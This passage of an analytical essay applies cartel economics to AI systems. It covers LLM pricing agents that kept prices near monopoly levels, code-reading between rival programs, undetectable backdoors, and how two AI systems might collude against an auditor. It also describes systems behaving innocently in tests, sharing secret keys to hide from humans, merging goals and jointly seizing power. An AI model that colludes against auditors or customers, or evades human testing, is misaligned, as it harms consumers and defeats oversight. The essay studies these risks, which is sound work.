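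Competition doesn't last in this kind of model. Suppose two contract reviewers both charge about 4 dollars and earn almost nothing. One revises its algorithm to match whatever the other charges, up to 10 dollars. This costs it nothing while the other stays at 4. The other decodes the new algorithm and sees that undercutting would win no customers, because its rival would match the cut. It also sees that if it charges 10, its rival will follow at once and each will earn 900 dollars a month, so it raises its price to 10.

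Competition remains stable under the folk theorem because the players choose their programs at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's offer to collude. In Salcedo's model, a firm can write such an offer into its code and wait for its rival to read it.

His result depends on both firms being unable to change their algorithms for a while. If the first firm to review its algorithm could replace it the moment the other raised its price, the offer might be a trap. The rival must also decode the algorithm correctly. An AI developer that changes its system every week, or keeps the code secret, meets these conditions much less well than one that publishes a fixed model once a year. His model also has only two firms, and no outsider who could serve the customers for less.

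### Language models that read and write programs

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can play games of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance.

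That would be accurate enough for collusion in the auditor example. If a system wrongly suspects an honest rival with probability f, the condition becomes q − f ≥ 1/3. If a reader is right 88% of the time about both honest and dishonest rivals, q is 0.88 and f is 0.12, so q − f is 0.76, well above 1/3. But the test was easy. Readers didn't have to predict how a program would treat another program that was reading it, and nobody had written the strategies to deceive a reader. Newer models would probably score higher, but they would probably also write more deceptive code.

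The same researchers had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Before writing each new version, a copy could study its opponent's previous program. The researchers told some copies only to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Programs designed mainly to mislead a reader were common only among the copies told to deceive, but those copies did not substantially outscore their opponents.

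The programs analysed their opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the models settled on simple programs that responded to the opponent's past moves. Collusion ordinarily arises this way, and these models seemed to choose it even when they could read all of their opponent's code. The researchers also used the scores to simulate which types of model would spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative models and populations of deceptive models were both stable. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the models that only maximised their score took over.

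Reading code can also help a system beat its rival. *RevengeBench* (2026) tests this with a coding agent that repeatedly revises its strategy against a fixed opponent. The agent gets either the opponent's real code, a reconstruction based on the opponent's behaviour, or no code. The reconstruction matters because a company that hides its code may still reveal much of it through its system's behaviour.

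### From code to weights

A pricing program may be a few pages of readable rules, but a large language model has billions of weights that aren't designed to be readable. A rival that wants to predict what the model will do can try to interpret the weights, or it can run the model and observe its behavior.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has made progress on the first approach. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced the steps by which one of Anthropic's models reached particular answers, though the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), four teams looked for a goal that the researchers had secretly trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data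 found it, but the fourth, which could only ask the model questions, did not.

These results suggest that reading a system's weights helps a rival predict its behavior, but not nearly well enough to be reliable in a single important encounter. A rival would also rarely have the training data. Methods have improved since 2025, but Duclaux and colleagues still say the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks has yet to be bridged.

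An AI system can run a rival's model without understanding its weights, which Cooper and colleagues count as an advantage of simulation over proof. But the simulation must include the instructions, documents and memories that the rival will have when it acts, and the rival must be unable to distinguish the simulation from the real situation. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a system tested only on certain inputs can behave in any way on all the others. A model that can tell a rival is simulating it can keep quiet in the simulation and report to the real auditor.

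A system that can't read its rival's weights might guess how cooperative the rival is from who developed it. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in 38 games and found that their rates of cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. The developer was the best predictor of how cooperative a model was. But OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A system that judged a rival by its developer's earlier models could therefore be badly wrong after the next release.

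### Are these the weights that are running?

Reading a rival's weights helps only if those weights will make the decision, and a company could show one model and run another. Duclaux and colleagues showed that if each player can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other but acts differently, the only stable outcomes (leaving aside programs chosen at random) are those of the ordinary game. In the auditor example, this means both systems report. They could still collude in a repeated game, but that would again require patience.

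One way to check that a rival is using the weights it has shown is to rerun a sample of its past answers on them. This is likely to catch regular use of different weights but unlikely to catch a single important use. Suppose the rival has kept records of 10,000 answers, including the random numbers used to generate them, and a checker reruns 300 chosen at random. If different weights produced 1% of the answers, the checker has a 95% chance of catching at least one. If different weights produced only the single answer given to the auditor, the chance of catching it is 3%.

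Cryptography can prove that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model's weights. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) describes one method, which took just under 15 minutes to create a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. That is slow for everyday use but might be acceptable for one crucial decision.

Even a perfect proof covers only the model, so a rival that has verified every weight still has to worry about the people who own the system. The company might run a second system that talks to the auditor, or an employee might read the first system's records and report what they contain.

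### Hidden backdoors

The weights could contain a hidden backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed how someone who trains a model can plant one. The model behaves normally until it receives an input with a slight, carefully chosen change, and then it gives whatever answer the attacker wants. Only someone with a secret key can work out what change to make.

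One of their methods works with any model that sorts inputs into categories. It uses digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. Someone who can only test the model has practically no chance of finding an input that sets off the backdoor, because finding one would be as hard as forging a signature. Someone who reads the code might still notice the part that checks signatures. Another method hides the backdoor even from a reader with all the weights and training data, under standard assumptions in cryptography. They proved this only for certain simple networks in which the trainer picks some of the weights at random, so the proof doesn't show that anyone can do the same in a large language model.

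*Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) comes closer to current systems, because it describes a backdoor for the type of network behind language models. A defender cannot set off this backdoor, even with full access to the weights. The design aims to hide the trigger, which is easier than hiding every sign that a backdoor exists.

Backdoors make collusion harder, because a developer may be able to use one to make a system talk even if the system intends to keep quiet. The system might not know about the backdoor, so it couldn't reassure its rival. Still, collusion doesn't require certainty. In the auditor example, inspection that caught half of all hidden plans to report, with no false alarms, would be enough to deter reporting. Stopping the three contract reviewers from undercutting each other in a single month would take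 a higher detection rate, with q at two thirds.

### Merging goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, thinks highly capable systems will overcome these obstacles. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they can coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. He has called this kind of agreement a "logical handshake" and expects it to exclude humans.

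The programs described above show that Yudkowsky's idea is coherent. Two agents with opposed interests can cooperate in a single encounter, with no court to enforce the deal and no future dealings to protect. But this has been shown only for short programs whose text is certainly the text that runs. Yudkowsky is talking about systems far more capable than people, so the limits of today's interpretability don't refute his argument. They do mean that it rests on a prediction about what such systems will be able to verify.

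Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, suggested a different approach in *An Alternative Approach to AI Cooperation*. He built on Tim Freeman's proposal for how one AI system could prove to another what code it runs. In Freeman's proposal, both systems watch the construction of a new machine that runs the agreed code. The first system then hands everything it controls to the new machine and shuts down. Dai pointed out that the second system could do the same, which would merge the two into one machine that pursues a compromise between their goals. Neither system would have to read billions of the other's old weights, but both must still be able to trust the new design.

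The merged machine might maximise a weighted sum of the two original goals. In the auditor example, it would keep quiet on both sides as long as each goal had a weight between a quarter and three quarters. With a more lopsided weighting, it would sacrifice 3 points for one side to gain 1 for the other. After the merger, neither party is left to cheat or to punish, so patience and monitoring no longer matter. The difficulty comes before the merger, when the systems must agree on the weights and each must be sure that the other has handed over everything.

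Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, doubts that it will work quite this way. He thinks an AI system's values probably won't fit into an explicit formula that can be added to another system's. Systems may also remain unsure whether others are lying about the code they run and the data they use. He isn't sure these problems would cripple negotiations, but he thinks systems at around human level are unlikely to cooperate this closely, because developers will probably not select them for the ability to model others as heavily as evolution selected humans for it. However, in the results on reading code, models trained for general use and programming were fairly good at predicting strategic programs, which counts somewhat against his argument about selection.

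The systems that companies run today also face a practical barrier. They do not own the computers they run on, so neither rival could hand over its resources unless its owner allowed it or failed to stop it.

### Who else can read?

If a company publishes its model's weights, rival AI systems can study them, but so can governments, researchers and customers. Most of the information that would let two systems trust each other would also let humans predict their behavior. A rule such as "keep quiet if the other system will" is as visible to a human as to a rival. Humans can also test copies of both systems with a simulated auditor to see whether the systems protect each other.

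The systems can't easily avoid this by behaving well only in tests. If they can tell a human's simulation from a real audit, they can probably recognize a rival's simulation too, and then the rival has no reason to trust the results.

Collusion becomes harder to detect if the systems can read something that humans can't. AI systems may become much better than people at interpreting weights, and people who rely on AI tools to do this would have to trust that the tools weren't colluding too. Two systems might also share a secret key, so that each could behave innocently in every human test and collude only after receiving a signed message from the other. The mathematics that lets a developer hide a backdoor from a rival could in principle also hide this arrangement from developers, but the systems would first need to agree on the key and build it into their own weights without anyone noticing.

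Keeping weights secret has the opposite effect, because a developer that guards its weights against theft also stops rival systems from reading them, while its own staff can still inspect the model. The staff would see only one side of any arrangement, but that may be enough, since a system's willingness to protect a rival from auditors is a warning sign whether or not the rival would do the same.

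## Do differences between the systems, or new entrants, break collusion?

So far, the three contract reviewers have had the same costs, capacity and patience. Real AI systems differ in all three, and economists mostly find that such differences make collusion harder.

Rivals that differ from each other struggle to agree on terms. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that a firm with low costs usually wants a lower collusive price than its rivals do, and that when costs are unequal there may be no obvious price for all of them to choose. Differences also tend to give one rival more to gain from cheating or less to lose from punishment.

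### Unequal shares and unequal costs

If two reviewers charge 10 dollars and split the 300 jobs 70% to 30%, the smaller one makes 540 dollars a month and could make nearly 1,800 by undercutting. A seller's critical discount factor here is 1 minus its share of the market, so the smaller reviewer needs a δ of at least 0.7, compared with 0.5 under an equal split. The larger reviewer needs just 0.3, but the collusion lasts only if both keep charging 10 dollars.

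Identical sellers have no obvious reason to split the work so unevenly, so Ivaldi and colleagues treat unequal shares as a likely sign of an underlying difference between the sellers. When there is such a difference, an uneven split can make collusion easier. Suppose one reviewer's costs are 4 dollars a job and the other's are 6. In a price war, the cheaper one can charge just under 6, take every job and still make 600 dollars a month. With equal shares, it needs a δ of 0.75 to keep colluding. If it does 60% of the jobs instead, both reviewers need only 0.6. That is still above the 0.5 that identical reviewers would need with equal shares, so the cost difference makes collusion harder even with the best division of the work. If the second reviewer's costs were 7 dollars or more, the cheaper one would earn at least as much from a price war as from colluding with equal shares.

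A system that does better work at the same cost poses the same problem, since it too would do well in a price war.

General-purpose AI systems often compete in several markets at once, which can offset these differences. One system may be better at contracts and the other at code, so each is vulnerable in one market. Contact in a second market can also make collusion in the first more stable. Ivaldi and colleagues give the example of two firms that are alone in one market and face a third firm in another, equally profitable one. If the markets are treated separately, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.5 in the first and 0.67 in the second. If the two firms treat the markets together and leave the third firm a larger share of the second, 0.6 is enough for both.

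### Unequal capacity

A seller with little capacity can't take many customers by cheating or do much damage in a price war. Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, worked out the combined effect of these two limits for sellers that each keep a constant share of the market. If the smaller sellers can't serve the whole market without the largest one, the threshold is the largest seller's share of total capacity. If they can, it is 1 − M/K, where M is the size of the market and K is total capacity. In both cases, a seller's capacity beyond the size of the market doesn't count.

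| Reviews each system can do per month (market of 300) | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|
| 150, 150 and 150 | 0.33 |
| 300 and 150 | 0.67 |
| 300, 300 and 300 | 0.67 |
| 600 and 300 | 0.50 |
| 600, 150 and 150 | 0.50 |

The second row shows the first row after two of its systems merge. Collusion becomes harder even though there are fewer rivals, because the small system that remains can take only half the jobs in a price war. Merging two systems in the third row makes collusion easier, since each of them could already do all the work. The last row is an exception to the rule that similar systems collude more easily. It has the same total capacity as the third row, but much of that capacity sits idle in one large system, and the two small ones gain less by undercutting.

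Compte and colleagues applied this to Nestlé's 1992 bid for Perrier, a rival seller of bottled water in France. They estimate that Perrier could have produced more than 13.7 billion litres a year for a market of 5.25 billion, while Nestlé and the third large seller, BSN, could each produce 1.8 billion. On those figures, ignoring small local producers, the merger alone would have raised the threshold from 0.59 to 0.74. But Nestlé also planned to pass the Volvic brand to BSN, which would have left two companies of similar size. If they had split the capacity evenly, the threshold would have fallen to 0.5. The European Commission rejected both versions and approved the deal only after Nestlé promised to sell several brands and three billion litres of capacity to another company.

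For AI systems, capacity mostly means computing power. If one company has far more of it than the others, its system may be the hardest to keep colluding. But customers wouldn't necessarily benefit. Compte and colleagues point out that when the small sellers have very little capacity, the large one can charge close to the monopoly price without colluding.

### Unequal patience and mavericks

A seller of identical goods with discount factor δ will keep to the collusive price as long as its market share is at least 1 − δ, so less patient sellers need larger shares. For all n sellers to collude, these minimum shares must add up to no more than 1, which means that the sellers' average discount factor must be at least (n − 1)/n. *Leader-Driven Collusion* (Ortner, 2026) traces this result to *Collusion among asymmetric firms* (Harrington, 1989), which proved it for arrangements that stay the same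 over time. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* (Obara and Zincenko, 2017) showed that the limit also applies when the arrangement changes over time.

Suppose two of the contract reviewers have a δ of 0.9 and the third, which its developer may soon retire, has a δ of 0.2. With equal shares, the third would cut its price at once. If the other two do only 30 jobs a month each and leave the third 240, all three are just willing to keep the price high. This goes against the evidence from bankrupt cartel members, which suggested that collusion is only as strong as its least patient member.

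The two views are compatible because they apply to different ways of dividing the market. Obara and Zincenko assume that sellers can divide it flexibly by communicating. Systems that don't communicate would have to discover that one of them needs 80% of the work, and any of them could pretend to be impatient in order to get a larger share. If customers instead split evenly between sellers with the same price, whether collusion holds depends on the least patient seller.

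A maverick is a rival whose costs, goals or prospects make it unwilling to collude. Ivaldi and colleagues advise checking whether the trait that makes it a maverick will last. An AI company that is running out of money might undercut its rivals this year and stop as soon as it finds an investor.

A maverick with unusual goals could resist collusion for longer. Offering extra jobs can persuade a system that wants jobs to cooperate, but probably not one that cares about telling its users the truth. If such a system finds collusion worse than competition, no discount factor is high enough to keep it colluding.

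Rivals might buy the maverick instead. In the laboratory markets studied in *Mergers, Mavericks, and Tacit Collusion*, participants sent most of their merger offers to the sellers who kept cutting prices, though those sellers were reluctant to accept. A company that bought a maverick AI system could also retrain it.

### When a leader helps

A clear leader can make coordination easier even though it makes the group less alike. If one seller sets its price first and the rest copy it, nobody has to guess the terms. The leader also has less reason to cheat, because the others see its price before they set their own. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, found that price leadership makes the conditions for collusion easier to meet when some firms are more patient than others.

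Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos report in *Asymmetric Cartels* that many convicted cartels had a leader much larger than its rivals. They suggest that organising collusion has a cost that firms cannot split, and that a large firm is better able to bear it.

In the arrangement that suits the leader best in Ortner's model, three equally patient contract reviewers with a δ of 0.9 would start with the leader doing all the work in the first month at a price of $9.40. From then on the price would be $10, and the leader would keep 80% of the jobs while each follower got 10%. The followers accept a month without work because undercutting at $9.40 would earn them no more than their future share is worth. With more followers, the price climbs for longer before it reaches the monopoly level. This is consistent with the lysine and citric acid cartels, in which the largest producers approached the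 others and prices then rose gradually, but a new cartel might also raise prices slowly to avoid attracting attention.

Leadership could matter more for terms other than price, because those terms are harder to agree on without talking. If the most widely used AI system stopped showing customers how it reached its answers, its rivals could do the same without discussing it.

### Copies, cousins and strangers

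Rival AI systems that run the same model will be far more alike than any two firms. They have the same abilities and similar costs, and they tend to answer the same question in the same way. If three reviewers each choose at random between charging 10 dollars and 8, all three agree one time in four. If each has a 90% chance of choosing 10, they agree 73% of the time. Copies of a model with similar instructions could agree even more often without exchanging a message.

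Different models trained on much the same human writing probably share some focal points, such as round numbers and equal splits. But the wide spread in Affonso's tests suggests that models with similar training data can still differ greatly in how readily they cooperate. Only experiments with mixed groups can show how such models behave together.

Similarity between systems might also partly substitute for reading a rival's code. In *Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium*, Oesterheld and co-authors (2023) studied games like the auditor example in which players see a single number that measures how different they are from each other. A system can then follow a rule such as "keep quiet if the difference is small". If one owner switches its system to reporting, the difference grows and the other system reports as well. They proved that this number can support the same cooperative outcomes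 as full access to each other's code, and simple machine-learning programs learned to cooperate this way.

A measure of similarity between systems has to capture the differences that affect collusion. Two copies of a model might agree on 10,000 test questions even though one of them has a private instruction to report to the auditor.

A copy might also treat its own choice as evidence of what the other copy will do. Let m be the probability that both make the same choice. In the auditor example, keeping quiet earns 3m points on average, and reporting earns m + 4(1 − m). A system that reasons this way therefore keeps quiet if m is at least two thirds. Decision theorists disagree about whether it should reason this way, since its choice doesn't cause the other copy to do anything.

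Identical copies can still compete hard if they have opposing tasks. Two copies of a chess program each try to win, even though they share the same code. If two companies tell their copies of a model to win as many customers as possible, both copies may decide to undercut each other because they reason alike. Copies in different roles also learn less from each other's choices, since how a copy would act when writing a set of accounts is weak evidence of how it would act when auditing them.

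Differences in goals have the least predictable effect on collusion. Systems with different goals may disagree about what good terms are, and one of them is more likely to be a maverick. But they may also compete for less. If one mainly wants computing power and the other mainly wants less oversight, each can concede what it values less. A loose parallel in economics is products that appeal to different customers. Ivaldi and colleagues call the effect on collusion ambiguous, because loyal customers make undercutting less profitable but also make price wars a weaker punishment for it.

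AI systems that are more alike may leave less evidence of collusion. *Explicit vs Tacit Collusion* (Garrod and Olczak, 2017) compared firms' incentives to form a cartel with their incentives to collude tacitly, and found that cartels are less likely in markets with a few similar firms. A cartel helps firms monitor each other better but exposes them to the risk of a penalty, and a few similar firms can often collude without one. A few similar AI systems might likewise have little need to exchange the messages that an investigator would look for.

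### Pulling ahead and falling behind

AI systems change quickly, so rivals that are alike now may soon differ. But the risk of an unexpected breakthrough matters little if the rivals react fast enough. If a breakthrough that ends the collusion comes once every three months on average, and rivals respond to a price cut within a day, the threshold for collusion among three sellers rises only from 0.667 to 0.674.

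A breakthrough that one system knows is coming does more damage to collusion. Suppose one contract reviewer's next version, due in a month, will cut its costs from 4 dollars to 2. It could then make 600 dollars a month even in a price war, compared with 800 from collusion. Undercutting now would earn it an extra 1,200 dollars and cost it only 200 a month afterward, so collusion holds only if δ is at least 0.86. If the new version cut its costs to 1 dollar, it would earn 900 dollars a month from either a price war or collusion, so it would undercut now however patient it was. Rivals that know the release date have a reason to cut their own prices first.

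This temptation is stronger still if a brief lead can become permanent. Ivaldi and colleagues describe markets where customers want to use whatever others use, so one round of undercutting can win the whole market for the firm that cheats and leave its rivals unable to retaliate. An AI system that improves by learning from its customers' work could gain a similar advantage from one month of low prices. If several systems were planning to seize power together, one that pulled far enough ahead might no longer need the others.

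*A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars* (1999) models firms that can invest, enter and leave the market. In this model, collusion is hard to sustain when one firm falls behind its competitors or when a low-quality firm enters.

### Newcomers and computing power

High prices attract new sellers. Ivaldi and colleagues consider a newcomer that appears in any period with probability μ, charges the competitive price and leaves again. Such entry reduces the future profit a colluder would lose by cheating, but leaves the immediate gain from cheating unchanged. For two sellers, the lowest δ that sustains collusion becomes 1/(2 − μ), and the same reasoning gives 2/(3 − μ) for three. The three contract reviewers would need a δ of at least 0.71 if μ were 0.2 and 0.95 if it were 0.9.

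AI systems that react within a day could meet even the second figure. But they would then collect the collusive profit in only one period in ten, so frequent entry could leave their collusion stable but nearly worthless.

A newcomer that stays may join the collusion. It might upset the terms until the larger group settles on new ones. Each extra member also raises the threshold for collusion. If the newcomer runs a copy of a model the others already use, or one trained on that model's answers, it might settle on the same terms quite quickly.

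Models with openly published weights make entry much cheaper, because a new company doesn't have to train its own. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. How much open models protect customers depends on how much more customers would pay for the better systems. Suppose customers would pay 10 dollars for a review by one of the three colluding systems and 7 for one by an open model, and each review costs 4 to produce. If many companies offer the open model at cost, its customers gain 3 dollars per review, so the colluders can't charge more than 7 without losing business to it. If the open model improves until customers would pay 9 for its reviews, the colluders can't charge more than 5. The critical discount factor is the same in both cases, so open models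 would limit what people lose to collusion without necessarily ending it.

All of this assumes that newcomers can get enough computing power to run the weights, even if the weights themselves are free. Suppose newcomers offer reviews as good as the colluders' for 7 dollars but can do only 30 a month. Together, the colluders make 1,620 dollars if they ignore the newcomers and keep charging 10, and about 900 if they cut their price to win back those 30 jobs. Ignoring the newcomers remains more profitable until the newcomers can do half of all the work. If computing power is scarce, new systems may therefore enter the market but stay too small to break the collusion, much as the European Commission believed of the small tour operators in the Airtours case.

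Scarcity also limits how many customers a colluder could take by cheating, so it can protect the collusion from its own members as well as from newcomers. The protection would be stronger if the companies behind the colluding systems also owned the data centres that newcomers rent, since they could raise the rent or refuse to rent to them. It would be weaker for work that an open model can do on a customer's own computer.

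## What have AI systems done when they could collude?

Researchers have mostly looked for collusion among AI systems in simulated markets. Each program sets a price, a formula calculates how many customers buy from each seller, and this repeats for hundreds of rounds. High prices alone don't show tacit collusion, since a program may charge too much only because it hasn't learned that a lower price would earn more profit. To tell the two apart, researchers have to find out what would happen to a program that undercut the others.

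### Programs that learn from their own profits

The early experiments used programs given no information about markets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues studied Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each price it could charge next, given the prices both sellers charged last time. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random, which it does less often as time goes on. It updates the table based on the profit it earns.

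These programs ended up charging more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude. They also learned to punish price cuts. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the high price over several periods. Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) calls this pattern the signature of tacit collusion.

Other economists doubt that all such results are collusion. Abada and Lambin, in *Artificial intelligence: Can seemingly collusive outcomes be avoided?* (2023), showed that similar prices can result from too little experimenting. Suppose two contract reviewers learn this way, and one first tries charging 9 dollars in a month when the other is trying 5. It gets no orders and records 9 as a bad price. If it seldom experiments again, it may keep charging 10, even though 9 would win every customer and its rival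 would not respond. Customers still overpay, but any competitor with better software could take the business.

*The impact of artificial intelligence design on pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2024) found that the outcome depends on whether a program also learns from the profits it would have made at prices it didn't charge. A reviewer that did this would soon learn that 9 dollars would have sold well in every other month.

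Calvano and colleagues can answer the objection for their own programs, since those programs did retaliate. But Q-learning is very slow. They count a program as having finished learning only once its preferred prices have stayed the same for 100,000 periods in a row, which would take more than 11 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. The CMA says research on algorithmic collusion has reached no overall consensus.

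### Petrol stations and online shops

Some evidence comes from real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2024). Where two stations competed locally, their profit margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

The result suggests that the two programs were affecting each other, because if the software had merely helped a station estimate what drivers would pay, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. It doesn't show that threats kept prices high, though, since the simple pricing formulas in Brown and MacKay's theory can also do that.

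Musolff found repricing patterns on Amazon that were consistent with tacit collusion. In a 2026 study, Adams and colleagues found that markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing, but those firms may differ from others in many ways. We can learn little from these findings about language models, which have only recently started to set real prices. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, but there is not much public data on these uses yet.

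### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices without special training, so it avoids the main practical problem with Q-learning. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents compete for 300 periods at a time. They gave each agent its own cost, the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, and let it leave notes for itself. They didn't tell it the demand formula or that its rival was a computer. With a cost of 1, the competitive price in this market is 1.47, and a company that owned both sellers would charge 1.93.

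Every agent's main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. One version of the instructions added that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability, and the other added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level under both versions, but they were much higher under the first, where profits were close to those of a monopoly. Under the second, the average price was 1.69, about 15% above the competitive price.

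When asked, the agents given the first version also answered that lower prices sell more, so the extra sentence changed their behavior without giving them new information. A shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about collusion.

To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and her co-authors searched the agents' notes for mentions of a price war. They found 239 among some 88,000 sentences, and 221 of these were about avoiding one. When they rewound the simulations to an earlier period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent chose a substantially higher price.

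This is better evidence than the notes alone because it shows that such a sentence affects the price. But only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war, so fear of one may explain only part of the increase. The prices also fit a pattern of reward and punishment. When one agent lowered its price, the other tended to follow, and the effect faded over several periods.

The result has held up in newer models, though more strongly in some than in others. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first version of the instructions, and the average price was 1.79. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested both versions on the cheaper DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were again higher with the first version, exceeding the competitive level in 16 of 21 runs but the monopoly level in only one. With the second version, the average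 price was below the competitive level.

### Rivals with less patience or less information

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same demand formula in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* to test whether differences between agents break collusion. Most of their agents ran a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before it answers. The instructions gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and short-sighted agents a factor of zero. Each row of the table averages ten runs of up to 1,000 periods.

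| The two agents | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but one can't see the other's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one running a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program still learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |

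The results for patience fit the theory fairly well. In this market the critical discount factor for two sellers is about 0.39, so two agents should be able to collude only if they are patient enough to have discount factors above that. Fish and her co-authors found that prices didn't change when they told GPT-4 agents that profit now is always better than profit later. The theory also explains this apparent exception, because a vague preference for earlier profits could easily leave an agent with a discount factor well above 0.39.

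When only one agent was patient, the price stayed 10% above the competitive level, although it should have fallen all the way to it. In a typical run, the patient agent held its price at about 1.65 and the short-sighted agent charged about 1.60, though the short-sighted agent would have earned the most by charging about 1.55. So the high price came partly from the patient agent not matching its rival's lower price, and partly from the short-sighted agent not undercutting enough.

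Something similar happened when one agent couldn't see the other's past prices. In a typical run, that agent settled on 1.60. The better-informed agent first raised its price to see whether the other would follow, got no response, and settled on 1.55. Stigler's theory would predict this.

I would be more cautious about the Q-learning results, because those programs had learned by playing against copies of themselves and then had at most 1,000 periods with a language model. Q-learning can need hundreds of thousands. Pairing different kinds of software may hinder collusion at first without preventing it permanently.

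### More agents

Keppo and his co-authors also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents, and reported prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. They measured all three against the competitive price for two sellers, but adding sellers lowers the competitive price, so the actual gaps were larger than reported. The table gives the corrected figures, calculated from the demand formula.

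| Agents | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Published increase | Corrected increase | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% | 22% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% | 0.62 |

The three agents charged the full monopoly price of 2.00. They may have settled on it because it is a round number and stood out, without working out that it was the most profitable price. Four agents took more than twice as long to settle as three, and five never settled within 1,000 periods. The price given for five is the lowest of their prices at the end of each run, so their average must have been somewhat higher.

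All of these agents had a discount factor of 0.95 in their instructions, well above every threshold in the table, so impatience doesn't explain why five agents did so much worse than three. It seems more likely that larger groups had trouble settling on a price without talking.

A smaller check with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per case, gave more extreme results. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, and two short-sighted ones charged 1.05. Neither price makes much sense for an agent maximising profit. At 2.31, well above the monopoly price, each agent earns only about 7% more than it would by competing. At 1.05, each barely covers its cost, and even a completely short-sighted seller should charge more. These agents seem to have reacted to the general idea of patience without working out what prices it implied.

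Differences between the GPT-5-mini agents again weakened collusion, but prices were still 36% above the competitive level when one agent was short-sighted and 42% above it when one had less information.

### Four companies' models in one market

Competing businesses will often use models from different developers. Lee tested this situation in a market with four sellers, using models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lee ran each of 11 combinations 20 times, with 200 periods per run, and instructed the agents to maximise total profit over an unknown number of rounds.

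A seller in this market earns 0.201 per period if all four charge the monopoly price of 2.05, and 0.082 if they all compete. If the others charge 2.05, the best price for a cheat is about 1.60, which brings in 0.355. The critical discount factor is therefore

(0.355 − 0.201) / (0.355 − 0.082) ≈ 0.56.

The minimum discount factor would be 0.75 for four sellers of identical goods. It is lower here because some customers prefer a particular seller, so a seller that cheats takes only about 59% of the market instead of all of it. The instructions gave agents no reason to be impatient, so in theory any of the four models could have sustained the monopoly price.

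The table's third column shows the share of the possible gain from collusion that the sellers obtained, where 0% is the profit from competing and 100% is the profit from charging the monopoly price. The last column gives the number of runs in which prices had almost stopped changing by the end.

| Models in the market | Average price | Share of the monopoly gain | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
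| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 35% | 1 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −4% | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −11% | 2 |
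| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

Groups of four or more human sellers in laboratory markets rarely collude without talking, so the Claude and Gemini results are striking. In 17 of the 20 all-Claude runs, the sellers earned close to the monopoly profit. They usually settled on a single price within 10 to 15 periods.

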